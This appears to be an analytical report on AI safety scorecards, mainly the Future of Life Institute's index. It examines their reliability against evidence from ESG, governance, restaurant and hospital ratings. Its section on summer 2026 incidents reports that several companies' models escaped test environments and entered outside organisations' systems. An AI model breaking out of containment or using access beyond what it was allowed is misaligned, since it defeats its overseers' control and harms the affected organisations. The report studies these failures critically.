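A few slightly higher grades would have brought OpenAI's overall grade back to C+. Suppose all seven reviewers graded its governance and one had given it a C+ instead of a C. That reviewer's grade would rise by 0.3, the governance average by 0.3 ÷ 7, or about 0.043, and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.007. Three changes of that size, in any domain, would be enough. If fewer reviewers graded each domain, two might be enough.

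Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left, one new reviewer had joined, and the institute had added two indicators. These changes could easily account for a 0.03 difference in OpenAI's score, even if the company had done nothing differently. Over a longer period its score has risen, from 2.10 in summer 2025.

OpenAI's domain grades changed more than its total. They fell in risk assessment (B to C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-), but rose in current harms (C- to C) and existential safety (D to D+). The governance grade is the most relevant to studying how the company makes decisions, but the scorecard gives only letters for each domain, so that fall might be as small as the overall one.

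Anthropic also missed a higher grade, falling 0.04 points short of a B-. Its weakest domain by far is existential safety, where it got a D+, which means a score between 1.3 and 1.7. Without that domain, its other five would average about 2.9, and its overall grade would be a B-. Someone who thinks the index's standards for existential safety are too strict could therefore reasonably conclude that Anthropic deserves a B-.

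The Future of Life Institute makes some mistakes in reporting its own results. In one passage it gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+, next to the score of 2.28, although its table has a C. It also writes, in both the full report and the web edition, that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety. This is true, but no company reached a C-, since the highest grade in the table is a D+. The table is therefore the better source for quoting grades.

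The whistleblowing scores also appear to contain an error. Google got 10 on all four items about AI-specific concerns, but the institute lists Google's average for that group as 9. If the four scores are right, Google's policy should score about 5.8 overall instead of 5.6, which would put it ahead of Anthropic's. The reviewers had this table when they graded the companies, but nobody can tell whether the discrepancy affected their grades.

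### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. It uses 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% on one it has put into practice in an exemplary way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) also uses 65 criteria to assess twelve frameworks. It adapts them from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and gives each a weight, whereas the Future of Life Institute leaves the weighting to its reviewers.

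SaferAI's July 2025 ratings came out in the same month as an edition of the AI Safety Index, so the two are easy to compare. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

| Company | SaferAI rating, July 2025 | AI Safety Index overall, July 2025 | AI Safety Index overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 22% | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
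| Google DeepMind | 20% | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 18% | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |

Both raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second in 2025. They disagreed about Google DeepMind, which came well ahead of Meta in the index but slightly behind it in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Only the index gives credit for research. A company that wrote an excellent framework but neglected everything else could do well in SaferAI's ratings and badly in the index.

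The raters' agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers choose the grades. If SaferAI overlooked a weakness in Anthropic's framework, the institute's reviewers might well overlook it too.

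Percentages from different raters are even harder to compare. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, once gave Google DeepMind's safety policies 75%, while SaferAI gave the company 20%. The centre was checking how well companies had responded to a list of policies requested by the British government, and Google DeepMind had not published a safety framework at the time. SaferAI was rating whether companies manage risk as a nuclear operator would, which is a harder test.

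AI Lab Watch is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman evaluates what leading companies do to prevent catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute uses the site's record of the companies' safety research and adds to it. Stein-Perlman also runs AI Safety Claims, which examines what companies claim about the safety of their models. He last updated both sites in September 2025, so they cover none of the models or policy changes of 2026. This is a serious gap because Anthropic revised its framework that year and weakened its promise to pause.

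Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, scores developers on what they disclose about their models. Disclosure helps outsiders assess safety, but a developer could release a dangerous model and still score well by describing it in detail. Berkeley researchers' approach is closer to SaferAI's. In April 2026 they assessed risk management at several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

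Investors also use commercial assessments from the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis and from MSCI, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance risks that could affect their finances. These firms mainly assess whether a company manages its risks well enough to protect shareholders, rather than whether its AI is safe for everyone else. Proxy advisers also have no vote to advise on at a private company such as OpenAI.

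### Keeping track of promises

A scorecard can also record whether companies keep their promises, as several indicators in the AI Safety Index do. This takes less judgement than grading how well companies manage risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and seven of the nine companies in the index signed up. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Z.ai and Mistral had not. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign up, have no framework either.

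It is harder to check whether a company does what its framework requires. Anthropic told the institute it had put most of its framework into practice. The institute admits it can't verify such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

The index also records which companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Mistral still came last in the index, so signing evidently does little to raise the score of a company that has not published its own framework.

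Breaking a promise doesn't necessarily lower a company's grade. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-.

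## Whether ratings measure good safety governance

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose even though the company had weakened its promise to pause, so an investor who sees a B- needs to know what the grade measures.

A rating can be tested by checking whether different raters reach similar conclusions about the same company, whether well-rated companies go on to have fewer failures, and whether the rating reflects what companies do or only what they publish. A rating can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, two raters who rely on the same mistaken news report can agree and both be wrong.

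AI scorecards are new and cover few companies, so the best evidence comes from older ratings of ordinary businesses.

### Agreement between raters

Investors have used ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance, since the 1980s. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two sets of ratings move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation between different agencies' credit ratings is 0.99. A company in the top tenth of one agency's ESG ratings could be below average in another's.

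The agencies agreed least about governance, where the average correlation between their ratings was only 0.30. Governance here covers things like boards and executive pay, not AI safety. Still, the low figure is discouraging for anyone hoping to judge from outside how a company makes decisions.

To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as lobbying and product safety. For each agency, they scored every company in each category and estimated how much weight the agency gave that category. These estimates reproduced the original ratings with 79–99% accuracy, so the researchers could use them to divide the disagreement into three parts. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

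| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share of disagreement | What it could look like for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters assess the same thing with different indicators | 56% | One rater reads the whistleblowing policy and another counts complaints of retaliation |
| Scope | Raters assess different things | 38% | One rater gives credit for safety research and another ignores it |
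| Weight | Raters value the same things differently | 6% | One rater counts governance for a sixth of the total and another for half |

Raters could easily agree on common weights, but this would achieve little. If AI scorecards resemble ESG ratings, the choice of evidence matters more than the Future of Life Institute's decision to let reviewers choose their own weights. A rater who read only Meta's whistleblowing policy would think the company reasonably good on whistleblowing, while one who looked only at its treatment of the former director who wrote a memoir would think it bad.

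Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and category.

The AI Safety Index may have a halo effect too. In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in all six domains. Perhaps companies that are careful about one thing are careful about everything, or reviewers' general opinion of a company influences all their grades. One could test this by checking whether the reviewer who graded Anthropic most generously on risk assessment also did so on governance, but the individual grades are confidential.

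Although ESG raters disagree, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings, though noisy, still contain some useful information, especially about stock returns. They oppose forcing all the agencies to use one standard, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. An investor can instead consult several raters, though this only helps if the raters make different mistakes.

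AI scorecards appear to agree more closely than ESG ratings do, but this comparison covers only five companies. For the five that both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rated in July 2025, the correlation between SaferAI's percentages and the index's scores is 0.86. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.1 to 0.99, which covers everything from no relationship to near-perfect agreement. A random ordering of the five companies would match the index's ranking at least as well as SaferAI's did about 12% of the time. The two raters also share some evidence, which probably raises the correlation.

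Comparing all nine companies in the 2026 index would be little help in judging whether ratings measure good safety governance, because four have no safety framework and any rater who looks for one will put them near the bottom. Knowing how to rank the companies that do have frameworks is more useful, but there are only five. The Berkeley assessment is a welcome third opinion on four of the five, though it adds no companies to the sample. It found that the four varied in how closely they followed recommended practices, according to eWeek.

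The choice of scorecard can still matter a lot for a single company. An investor citing a rating in a proposal at Meta could have made the company look average by choosing SaferAI's rating or bad by choosing the index.

### Predicting failures

Commercial firms that rate corporate governance have claimed that their ratings can help investors foresee trouble. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008), in *Rating the Ratings*, tested four such ratings from the end of 2005, each covering between 1,565 and 6,714 American companies. They examined whether better-rated companies later had fewer class-action lawsuits and fewer restatements (corrections to published accounts), and also looked at profits, market value and stock returns.

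The ratings hardly agreed with one another. The ISS and GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) ratings had a correlation of 0.48, but the other correlations were all close to zero.

GMI's rating was the best at predicting restatements. The researchers tested it on 1,489 companies, of which 108 restated their accounts. They first used financial data alone to flag any company with at least a 10% estimated chance of restating, then added GMI's rating.

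| Information used | Companies flagged | Flagged companies that restated | Restating companies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial data | 98 | 11 | 97 |
| Financial data and GMI's rating | 240 | 28 | 80 |

With the rating, the researchers caught 17 more of the companies that restated but also raised 125 more false alarms. The share of flagged companies that restated rose only from about 11% to about 12%. Predicting that no company would restate would have been right 93% of the time, more often than the researchers' predictions with or without the rating. An investor who fears a restatement far more than a false alarm might still want the rating.

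The results for lawsuits were similar. The best rating, from Audit Integrity, helped identify nine more of the companies that shareholders sued, but also produced 28 more false alarms. Even these figures may overstate the rating's usefulness, because the researchers built and tested their models on the same companies.

The Corporate Library, whose method most resembled that of the AI Safety Index, had analysts use their own judgement to grade each company from A to F. The grades did not predict restatements, and their link with lawsuits disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences such as company size. The grades were somewhat associated with later profits and stock returns, but this depended on how the researchers ran the analysis.

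ISS's rating, perhaps the best known of the four, predicted almost nothing. It also had little connection with ISS's voting advice, which suggests that ISS did not rely on it much. The published version of *Rating the Ratings* concludes that commercial rankings do not give shareholders useful information.

An index developed by academics initially did much better. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, scored about 1,500 large companies on 24 governance rules, most of which protect managers from takeovers. They calculated that an investor who bought the tenth of companies with the strongest shareholder rights and bet against the tenth with the weakest would have earned 8.5% a year more in the 1990s than the risk justified.

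Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, applied the same methods to the years from 2000 to 2008 and found no unusual returns. They think investors had learned to tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones. Until about 2001, well-governed companies were more likely to surprise investors and analysts with good earnings, but after that the difference disappeared. Press coverage of governance and the number of shareholder resolutions about it had risen sharply around the same time.

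The index was still associated with companies' market value and operating performance in the 2000s. A rating can therefore correctly identify well-governed companies without helping investors beat the market, because share prices already reflect what it measures. This makes stock returns a poor test of a safety rating. Shareholders also bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so a developer could expose everyone else to serious risk for years while its stock did well.

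*Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021) draws on three decades of companies' charters and reports an error rate of more than 80% in the index. Correcting the errors substantially weakens the link between governance and returns. The finding that the index continued to track company value relies on the same kind of data, so it may need rechecking too.

The other problem is that the studies by Gompers and colleagues and by Bebchuk and colleagues both left out companies with dual-class shares, because their governance is so unusual. Alphabet and Meta both have such shares. Even if the index worked perfectly for the companies in the sample, we could learn little from it about founder-controlled AI developers.

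Nobody can run a comparable test on AI developers yet. Daines and colleagues had 419 restatements to study across the four ratings and still found only weak effects, while the AI Safety Index covers just nine companies. If one of them caused a disaster next year, there would be a one-in-nine chance that it was the lowest-rated company even if the grades were meaningless. If three caused disasters and they were exactly the three with an F, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 84. That would be real evidence that the grades predict something, but it would exist only after three disasters.

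### What companies publish and what they do

The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that is secretive about good ones, since companies control most of what becomes public. It also leaves out some important practices. For example, it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

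Independent audits would help, but reviewers found that almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model could help people cause harm. Even the highest grades for risk assessment depended heavily on the companies' own accounts of their tests.

Reviewers can sometimes see that a company's conduct does not match its policies. They thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had this mismatch on whistleblowing. But they could notice it only because somebody had made the conduct public, for example by filing a complaint or talking to a journalist. A company that attracts less attention, or whose employees are more afraid to talk, may look better than it deserves.

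The current harms domain is the best evidence of conduct because the institute designed it to cover results rather than commitments, and outsiders can run standard safety tests on any model they can access. Anthropic still came first in this domain, with a B-, but the rest of the ranking differed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, and Meta got a D-. In the safety frameworks domain, where documents matter most, Meta got a C- and the two Chinese companies each got a D-.

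This suggests that the overall grades partly reward companies for documenting what they do, but it doesn't prove that Z.ai is safer than Meta. One reviewer objected that the domain did not fully represent the harm AI causes, and the institute says that good results on standard tests should count only as a minimum. Meta also runs some of the world's largest consumer services, so it has more opportunities to harm people, and more journalists are watching when it does.

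Disclosure laws could make the grades more informative. If every large developer had to publish the same facts, raters would have better reason to treat a missing fact as a bad sign. Berg and colleagues recommend harmonised disclosure for ESG ratings on similar grounds. The institute already gives its reviewers a guide to the legal requirements in California, New York and Illinois, but lets them decide how to use it.

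### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework isn't suited to the way it develops models, according to a report carried by NDTV. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly keep theirs on their own servers.

Four of the five lowest-rated companies make open models, and some indicators fit such models poorly. One covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once users have their own copy. Another covers monitoring models during internal use, which matters less if the same model is running on thousands of computers elsewhere. Open models also make it easier for outsiders to study their safety, and no indicator gives credit specifically for that.

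A developer can't recall an open model if it turns out to be dangerous. A scorecard that ignored this would be biased in favour of open models. The fair approach is to ask what else the developer does to make a release safe, such as testing the model more thoroughly beforehand.

Openness also can't explain why Mistral came last. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud make open models too, yet both scored more than twice what Mistral did. Mistral did badly on standard safety tests, which work equally well on open and closed models. It could also have published a whistleblowing policy, or the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, without changing how it releases models.

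Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. His reply is reasonable given Mistral's complaint about being misunderstood, but it does not address whether the indicators suit open models. Mistral could strengthen its case by saying which indicators it thinks are unfair and what should replace them.

### The summer 2026 incidents

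Within weeks of the index's June 2026 cut-off for evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests, and Google later did the same. eWeek noted that OpenAI's models had escaped from a restricted test of their hacking abilities.

These were the four companies with the highest grades. Four companies picked at random from the nine would have a 1 in 126 chance of being the top four. This calculation is rough, because one company's announcement may have prompted others to check their own records. Even so, something associated with high grades probably makes such incidents more likely to happen or to come to light.

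The simplest explanation is that the ratings are wrong, and the companies rated safest are really the most careless. The incidents do count against using the index to rank companies by how well they contain their models. None of its 37 indicators specifically assesses whether a company's test environment can contain the model. This is the problem of scope that Berg and colleagues describe, since a rating can't reliably predict a failure in something it doesn't assess.

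But the index had given these companies low grades for existential safety, a domain that includes an indicator on how companies monitor and control the models they use internally. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that domain, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. Reviewers also warned that companies paid too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ was therefore not a sign that it had its models under control.

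More capable models are another likely cause. A model can't break into another organisation's systems unless it is good at hacking, and the leading companies' models had recently become very good at it. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks on them without human help, sometimes for less than $50 a run. A company could improve its precautions and still have more accidents if the danger from its models grew faster. Hospitals that treat the sickest patients have a similar problem when people compare death rates. The fair solution is to adjust for how ill the patients were, but no AI scorecard makes an equivalent adjustment.

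The amount of testing probably matters as well, because companies that run more tests give their models more chances to escape from one. In the index, the four companies with known incidents also had the four highest grades for risk assessment, which rewards companies for running more tests. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and little of substance to evaluate at the companies below it. Testing still doesn't excuse letting a model out, since a careful company would secure the test environment first.

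Finally, the top four may have been more open about their failures. Daines and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with restatements. Researchers usually treat a restatement as a sign of bad governance, but a company can correct false accounts only if it has some ability to detect them. Similarly, a developer that keeps no proper records of what its models do may never learn that one of them got out. A company deserves less credit for candour when it only confirms what outsiders have already discovered.

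Capability and testing together seem to best explain why the incidents happened at these four companies. Openness may explain why the others announced no similar incidents, but that is harder to judge because an unreported incident looks the same as one that never happened.

Better data could separate these explanations. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 hacking tests and its models escape twice, while another runs 20 tests with no escapes. The first developer's observed escape rate is 0.2%, but the second's true rate could be as high as 14%, because 20 tests are too few to rule that out. To compare them fairly, a rater would need to know how many tests each company ran, how capable the models were, and whether the company or its victim noticed the escape first.

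The institute's new indicator on serious safety incidents covers how companies respond as well as what went wrong, so reviewers can use it to take some of this into account. They will have to decide how much credit a company deserves for reporting its own failure. If they penalise every known escape equally, the easiest way to get a good grade will be to run fewer tests and keep poor records.

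## Whether companies improve because they are rated

A company with a bad grade can become safer, or it can look for an easier way to raise its grade. Researchers have seen both responses in industries that have been rated for longer than AI.

### How a rating could change a company

The case for publicising ratings depends on outsiders treating badly rated companies worse. Law schools at first condemned the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, but applicants and employers used them, so the schools turned to activities that would raise their rank, even when the benefit to students was unclear. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) cites this case to illustrate the usual explanation that organisations respond to ratings because they fear losing the support of people they depend on.

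Investors may take a poor rating as a sign of future lawsuits or clean-up costs, and regulators may look more closely at the company. Even if no outsider reacts, its managers may dislike coming last. A rating also shows them which competitor to copy.

A rated company may work to raise its score on an indicator and neglect what the indicator is supposed to measure. It may stop giving the rater information. If its grade is good, it may even decide that it has been doing too much on safety.

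### Polluters and donors

In the early 1990s, KLD Research & Analytics began rating large American companies for investors who cared about social responsibility. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied KLD's environmental ratings. KLD had expanded its coverage, so they could compare newly rated companies with companies that were still unrated. Companies that received a poor rating later cut their toxic emissions more than unrated companies or those with better ratings did. Chatterji and Toffel had predicted this, and expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain.

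Sharkey and Bromley asked whether a company also responds when KLD rates its competitors. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and compared each with itself in other years, so permanent differences between companies could not explain the results. When the share of a company's competitors with a rating rose by one percentage point, the company's emissions were about 6.6% lower. This estimate is probably too large to take literally, since it implies that a ten-point rise would cut emissions by half, but the direction of the effect is more credible.

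The response also depended on how heavily the industry was regulated. Poorly rated companies in heavily regulated industries cut their emissions as KLD rated more of their competitors, but those in lightly regulated industries showed no clear response. Unrated companies responded only in heavily regulated industries, perhaps because they expected KLD to rate them next. If AI developers behave similarly, grades may gain influence as new state and European laws take effect.

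Competition also mattered, since poorly rated companies responded to rated competitors in industries where many firms shared the sales but not where a few firms dominated. AI developers compete fiercely, but only a handful make the most capable models, so it is unclear which kind of industry theirs resembles.

In Sharkey and Bromley's data, companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut emissions relative to unrated companies by at least as much as companies with poor ratings did. This does not fit the idea that companies improve because a bad grade shames them. Knowing that they were being watched may have mattered more than the criticism.

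Many of the improvements were also cheap. One electronics company released less lead simply by replacing a plating bath every 24 months instead of every 18. An AI developer can publish a whistleblowing policy almost as easily, but holding back a finished model would cost it far more.

A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it the rating. KLD rated companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity, and hoped that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) that the generous companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and the others did not respond. The generous companies had given more than the others for many years before the ratings, so they were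 probably not just returning to normal after an unusual year.

Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers did not want to look as if they were giving away shareholders' money. Analysts and institutional investors did eventually penalise companies with favourable ratings. An AI developer whose investors want faster releases could have a similar reason to avoid the top of a safety ranking. Anthropic's founders can ignore such investors more easily than the boards of Microsoft and Amazon can.

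### Restaurants and heart surgeons

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began issuing hygiene grade cards, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display them in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants and found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's hygiene score had not affected its revenue before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned 5% more than it would have with a B.

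Higher scores could mean that kitchens had become cleaner or that inspectors were grading more leniently. Jin and Leslie thought the kitchens were cleaner, because hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. The finding became famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% figure but doubted that the cards had caused it. They expanded the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. They also applied Jin and Leslie's method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading,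 and found nearly the same apparent effect.

Ho and colleagues also found that the original model wrongly assumed that food-related illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when the two moved in opposite directions. After dropping this assumption and using a comparison group that better matched Los Angeles, they no longer found the effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether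 one county's cards could have cut illness by 20% across the region at once. That seems hard to believe, especially because the decline began years before the cards.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners do seem to have acted on the grades. But without the hospital evidence, it is much harder to rule out that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that this happened over time, and that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego.

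New York City's experience is more encouraging. After the city introduced letter grades, Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But this figure also compares one place with the rest of its state, so a local outbreak could mislead researchers in the same way.

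Hospital report cards are the best-known case of a rating that did harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how patients fared after heart bypass surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying and ten with a 20% risk. Her expected death rate is 2.9%. If she turns away the ten sickest, it falls to 1%, although her surgery is no better. A state can adjust its figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon may notice things that aren't in the state's records.

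*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on elderly heart patients to study the cards' effect, and found that doctors and hospitals did become more selective. One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Overall, though, treatment used more resources and patients' health got worse, particularly among the very ill. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

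An AI developer can do something similar to turning away a sick patient by skipping a safety test that it expects to go badly.

### Why AI is a harder case

A restaurant's grade card shows diners a single letter about one subject when they are deciding where to eat. The grade is based on an inspection of the kitchen, and diners who dislike it can go next door. The AI Safety Index combines 37 indicators into a letter grade, and its reviewers have to rely mostly on what companies disclose. In summer 2026, a business that refused to buy from any developer graded below a C would have had only three of the nine rated developers to choose from.

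The diner also avoids a dirty restaurant because she would be the one to get ill. A business that buys access to an AI model has no comparable reason to worry that the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. It might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards, if they sometimes block legitimate work. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and a clearer scorecard would not remove it. Governments and investors with broad holdings have more reason to care about such risks than most customers do.

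Leslie warned against applying his results everywhere. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a report card for health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer, would probably work less well. Some customers want the lowest cost and others want the best care at any price, so the same grade would mean different things to them. The insurers might also change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria did not suit them.

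Better inspection would help AI raters, but the hospital report cards show that it would not be enough. New York and Pennsylvania published real patients' outcomes, and surgeons could still improve their figures by choosing whom to treat. An inspector at an AI company would need to know which tests the company chose not to run, as well as the results of those it ran.

### Have AI developers improved?

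The average score of the five American companies in the AI Safety Index has hardly changed. It was 1.76 in summer 2025, 1.87 that winter and 1.78 in summer 2026. Without xAI, whose score fell sharply, the average rose from 1.89 to 2.07 over the year. That modest rise is about 60% of the difference between a C and a C+, and changes in reviewers and indicators could account for some of it.

The clearest response to the index is that more companies answer its survey. Tegmark told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that companies initially had little or no interest in taking part, but that more than half did so in 2026. No law requires them to answer, so the institute can fairly take credit. Tegmark also said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Such an impact would be more impressive, but he runs the institute and has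 an interest in believing in it. It would be much better evidence if a company said it had changed a release decision because of the index.

The index could also have encouraged Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy, since so much of the survey concerns whistleblowing.

#### Meta's rise

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. It would have risen to fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the two companies just above it, xAI and Z.ai, both fell below that score. Its higher rank is therefore weak evidence that it improved.

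Meta's overall score rose by 0.22. Meta answered the survey this time, but the direct credit for answering would account for at most about 0.07 of the increase if reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally. Its answers may also have raised its scores in other domains.

The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta with a safety framework that describes in more detail how it identifies risks and how people might misuse its models. The added detail may have more to do with the law than with the index, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

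xAI's case supports the legal explanation, because it published a fuller framework even though it had stopped cooperating with the index. Mistral's case is less helpful to it, since Mistral signed the EU's code of practice but had still not published a framework. A legal deadline evidently does not move every company at the same speed.

#### xAI's silence

Economists have a theory of why companies might volunteer even unflattering information. If outsiders know nothing about a group of companies and assume each deserves a C, those that deserve an A or a B gain by proving it. Outsiders then lower their opinion of the companies that remain silent, so a company that deserves a C now gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst companies are silent.

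The restaurants Jin and Leslie studied behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Hygiene scores improved almost as much in cities where displaying the grade cards was optional as in cities where it was compulsory, although restaurants in the first group may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

In the summer 2026 index, the four companies that did not answer the survey had the four lowest scores, partly because not answering lowers a company's score. The theory also explains why the index has little influence on such companies. F is the lowest grade, so a company that already expects an F cannot get a worse grade by ignoring the survey.

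xAI had answered the survey for the winter edition and still received a D, so it may have decided that answering was not worth the trouble. Another possibility is that its parent company's lawyers were being careful, since SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. That explanation is weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also heading for the stock market and both answered.

xAI's silence cannot by itself account for most of the fall in its score. Losing the direct credit would again cost at most about 0.07 points, and xAI lost 0.52. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked dangerous test results to decisions about releases. It is unclear how much of this was new and how much xAI could have corrected by answering.

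#### The weakened promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pledges to pause, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that ratings make companies improve. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors are doing. Axios reported that reviewers described the changes as "moving the goalposts".

Competition is the most likely cause, as advocates of compulsion would expect. The four companies' grades in the winter edition ranged from C+ to D, yet all four moved in the same direction. If bad grades had pushed companies to strengthen their promises, or good grades had made them complacent, the companies would probably have differed more.

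The companies' statements about pausing also suggest that they were worried about competitors. In 2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, each proposal would take effect only if several well-funded companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same terms, which outsiders could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

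A weaker promise can be more honest. If a company would never have paused while its competitors carried on, dropping its promise to pause gives outsiders a more accurate idea of what it will do. New laws could encourage this honesty unhelpfully, since a company that expects a regulator to enforce its framework has good reason to promise less. But an unconditional promise gives employees and investors something to cite when managers are tempted to break it, whereas managers can much more easily justify breaking a promise that depends on what competitors do.

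The index did little to penalize the retreat, since Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose anyway. Even if reviewers had lowered that grade by a full letter, Anthropic's overall score would have fallen only from 2.66 to about 2.49, and the company would still have received a C+ and ranked first.

The institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Restoring the promise while competitors kept their conditions would be expensive, and it would be stronger evidence than any new policy document that outside criticism can change what a developer is willing to give up.

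## What shareholders have asked AI companies to do, and how they voted

Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, one of them could ask it to restore its promise to pause. Nobody appears to have put a request like that to a vote at any company between 2024 and 2026. Glass Lewis and Zepralka et al. both reviewed AI proposals, and neither mentions any on catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI systems or compliance with a safety framework.

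Probably nobody filed such a proposal, or a company settled one in private. Companies probably did not keep any off the ballot, since about nine in ten AI proposals reach a vote. Many AI proposals come from climate investors, religious orders, pension funds and conservative activists, who have mostly extended their existing campaigns to AI.

### The votes

Zepralka and colleagues count 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. None won a majority, and median support in 2026 was about 10%. The count depends on what qualifies as an AI proposal. Universal Asset Owners (2026), a daily briefing for large investors, cites a tally of eight for the 2026 season.

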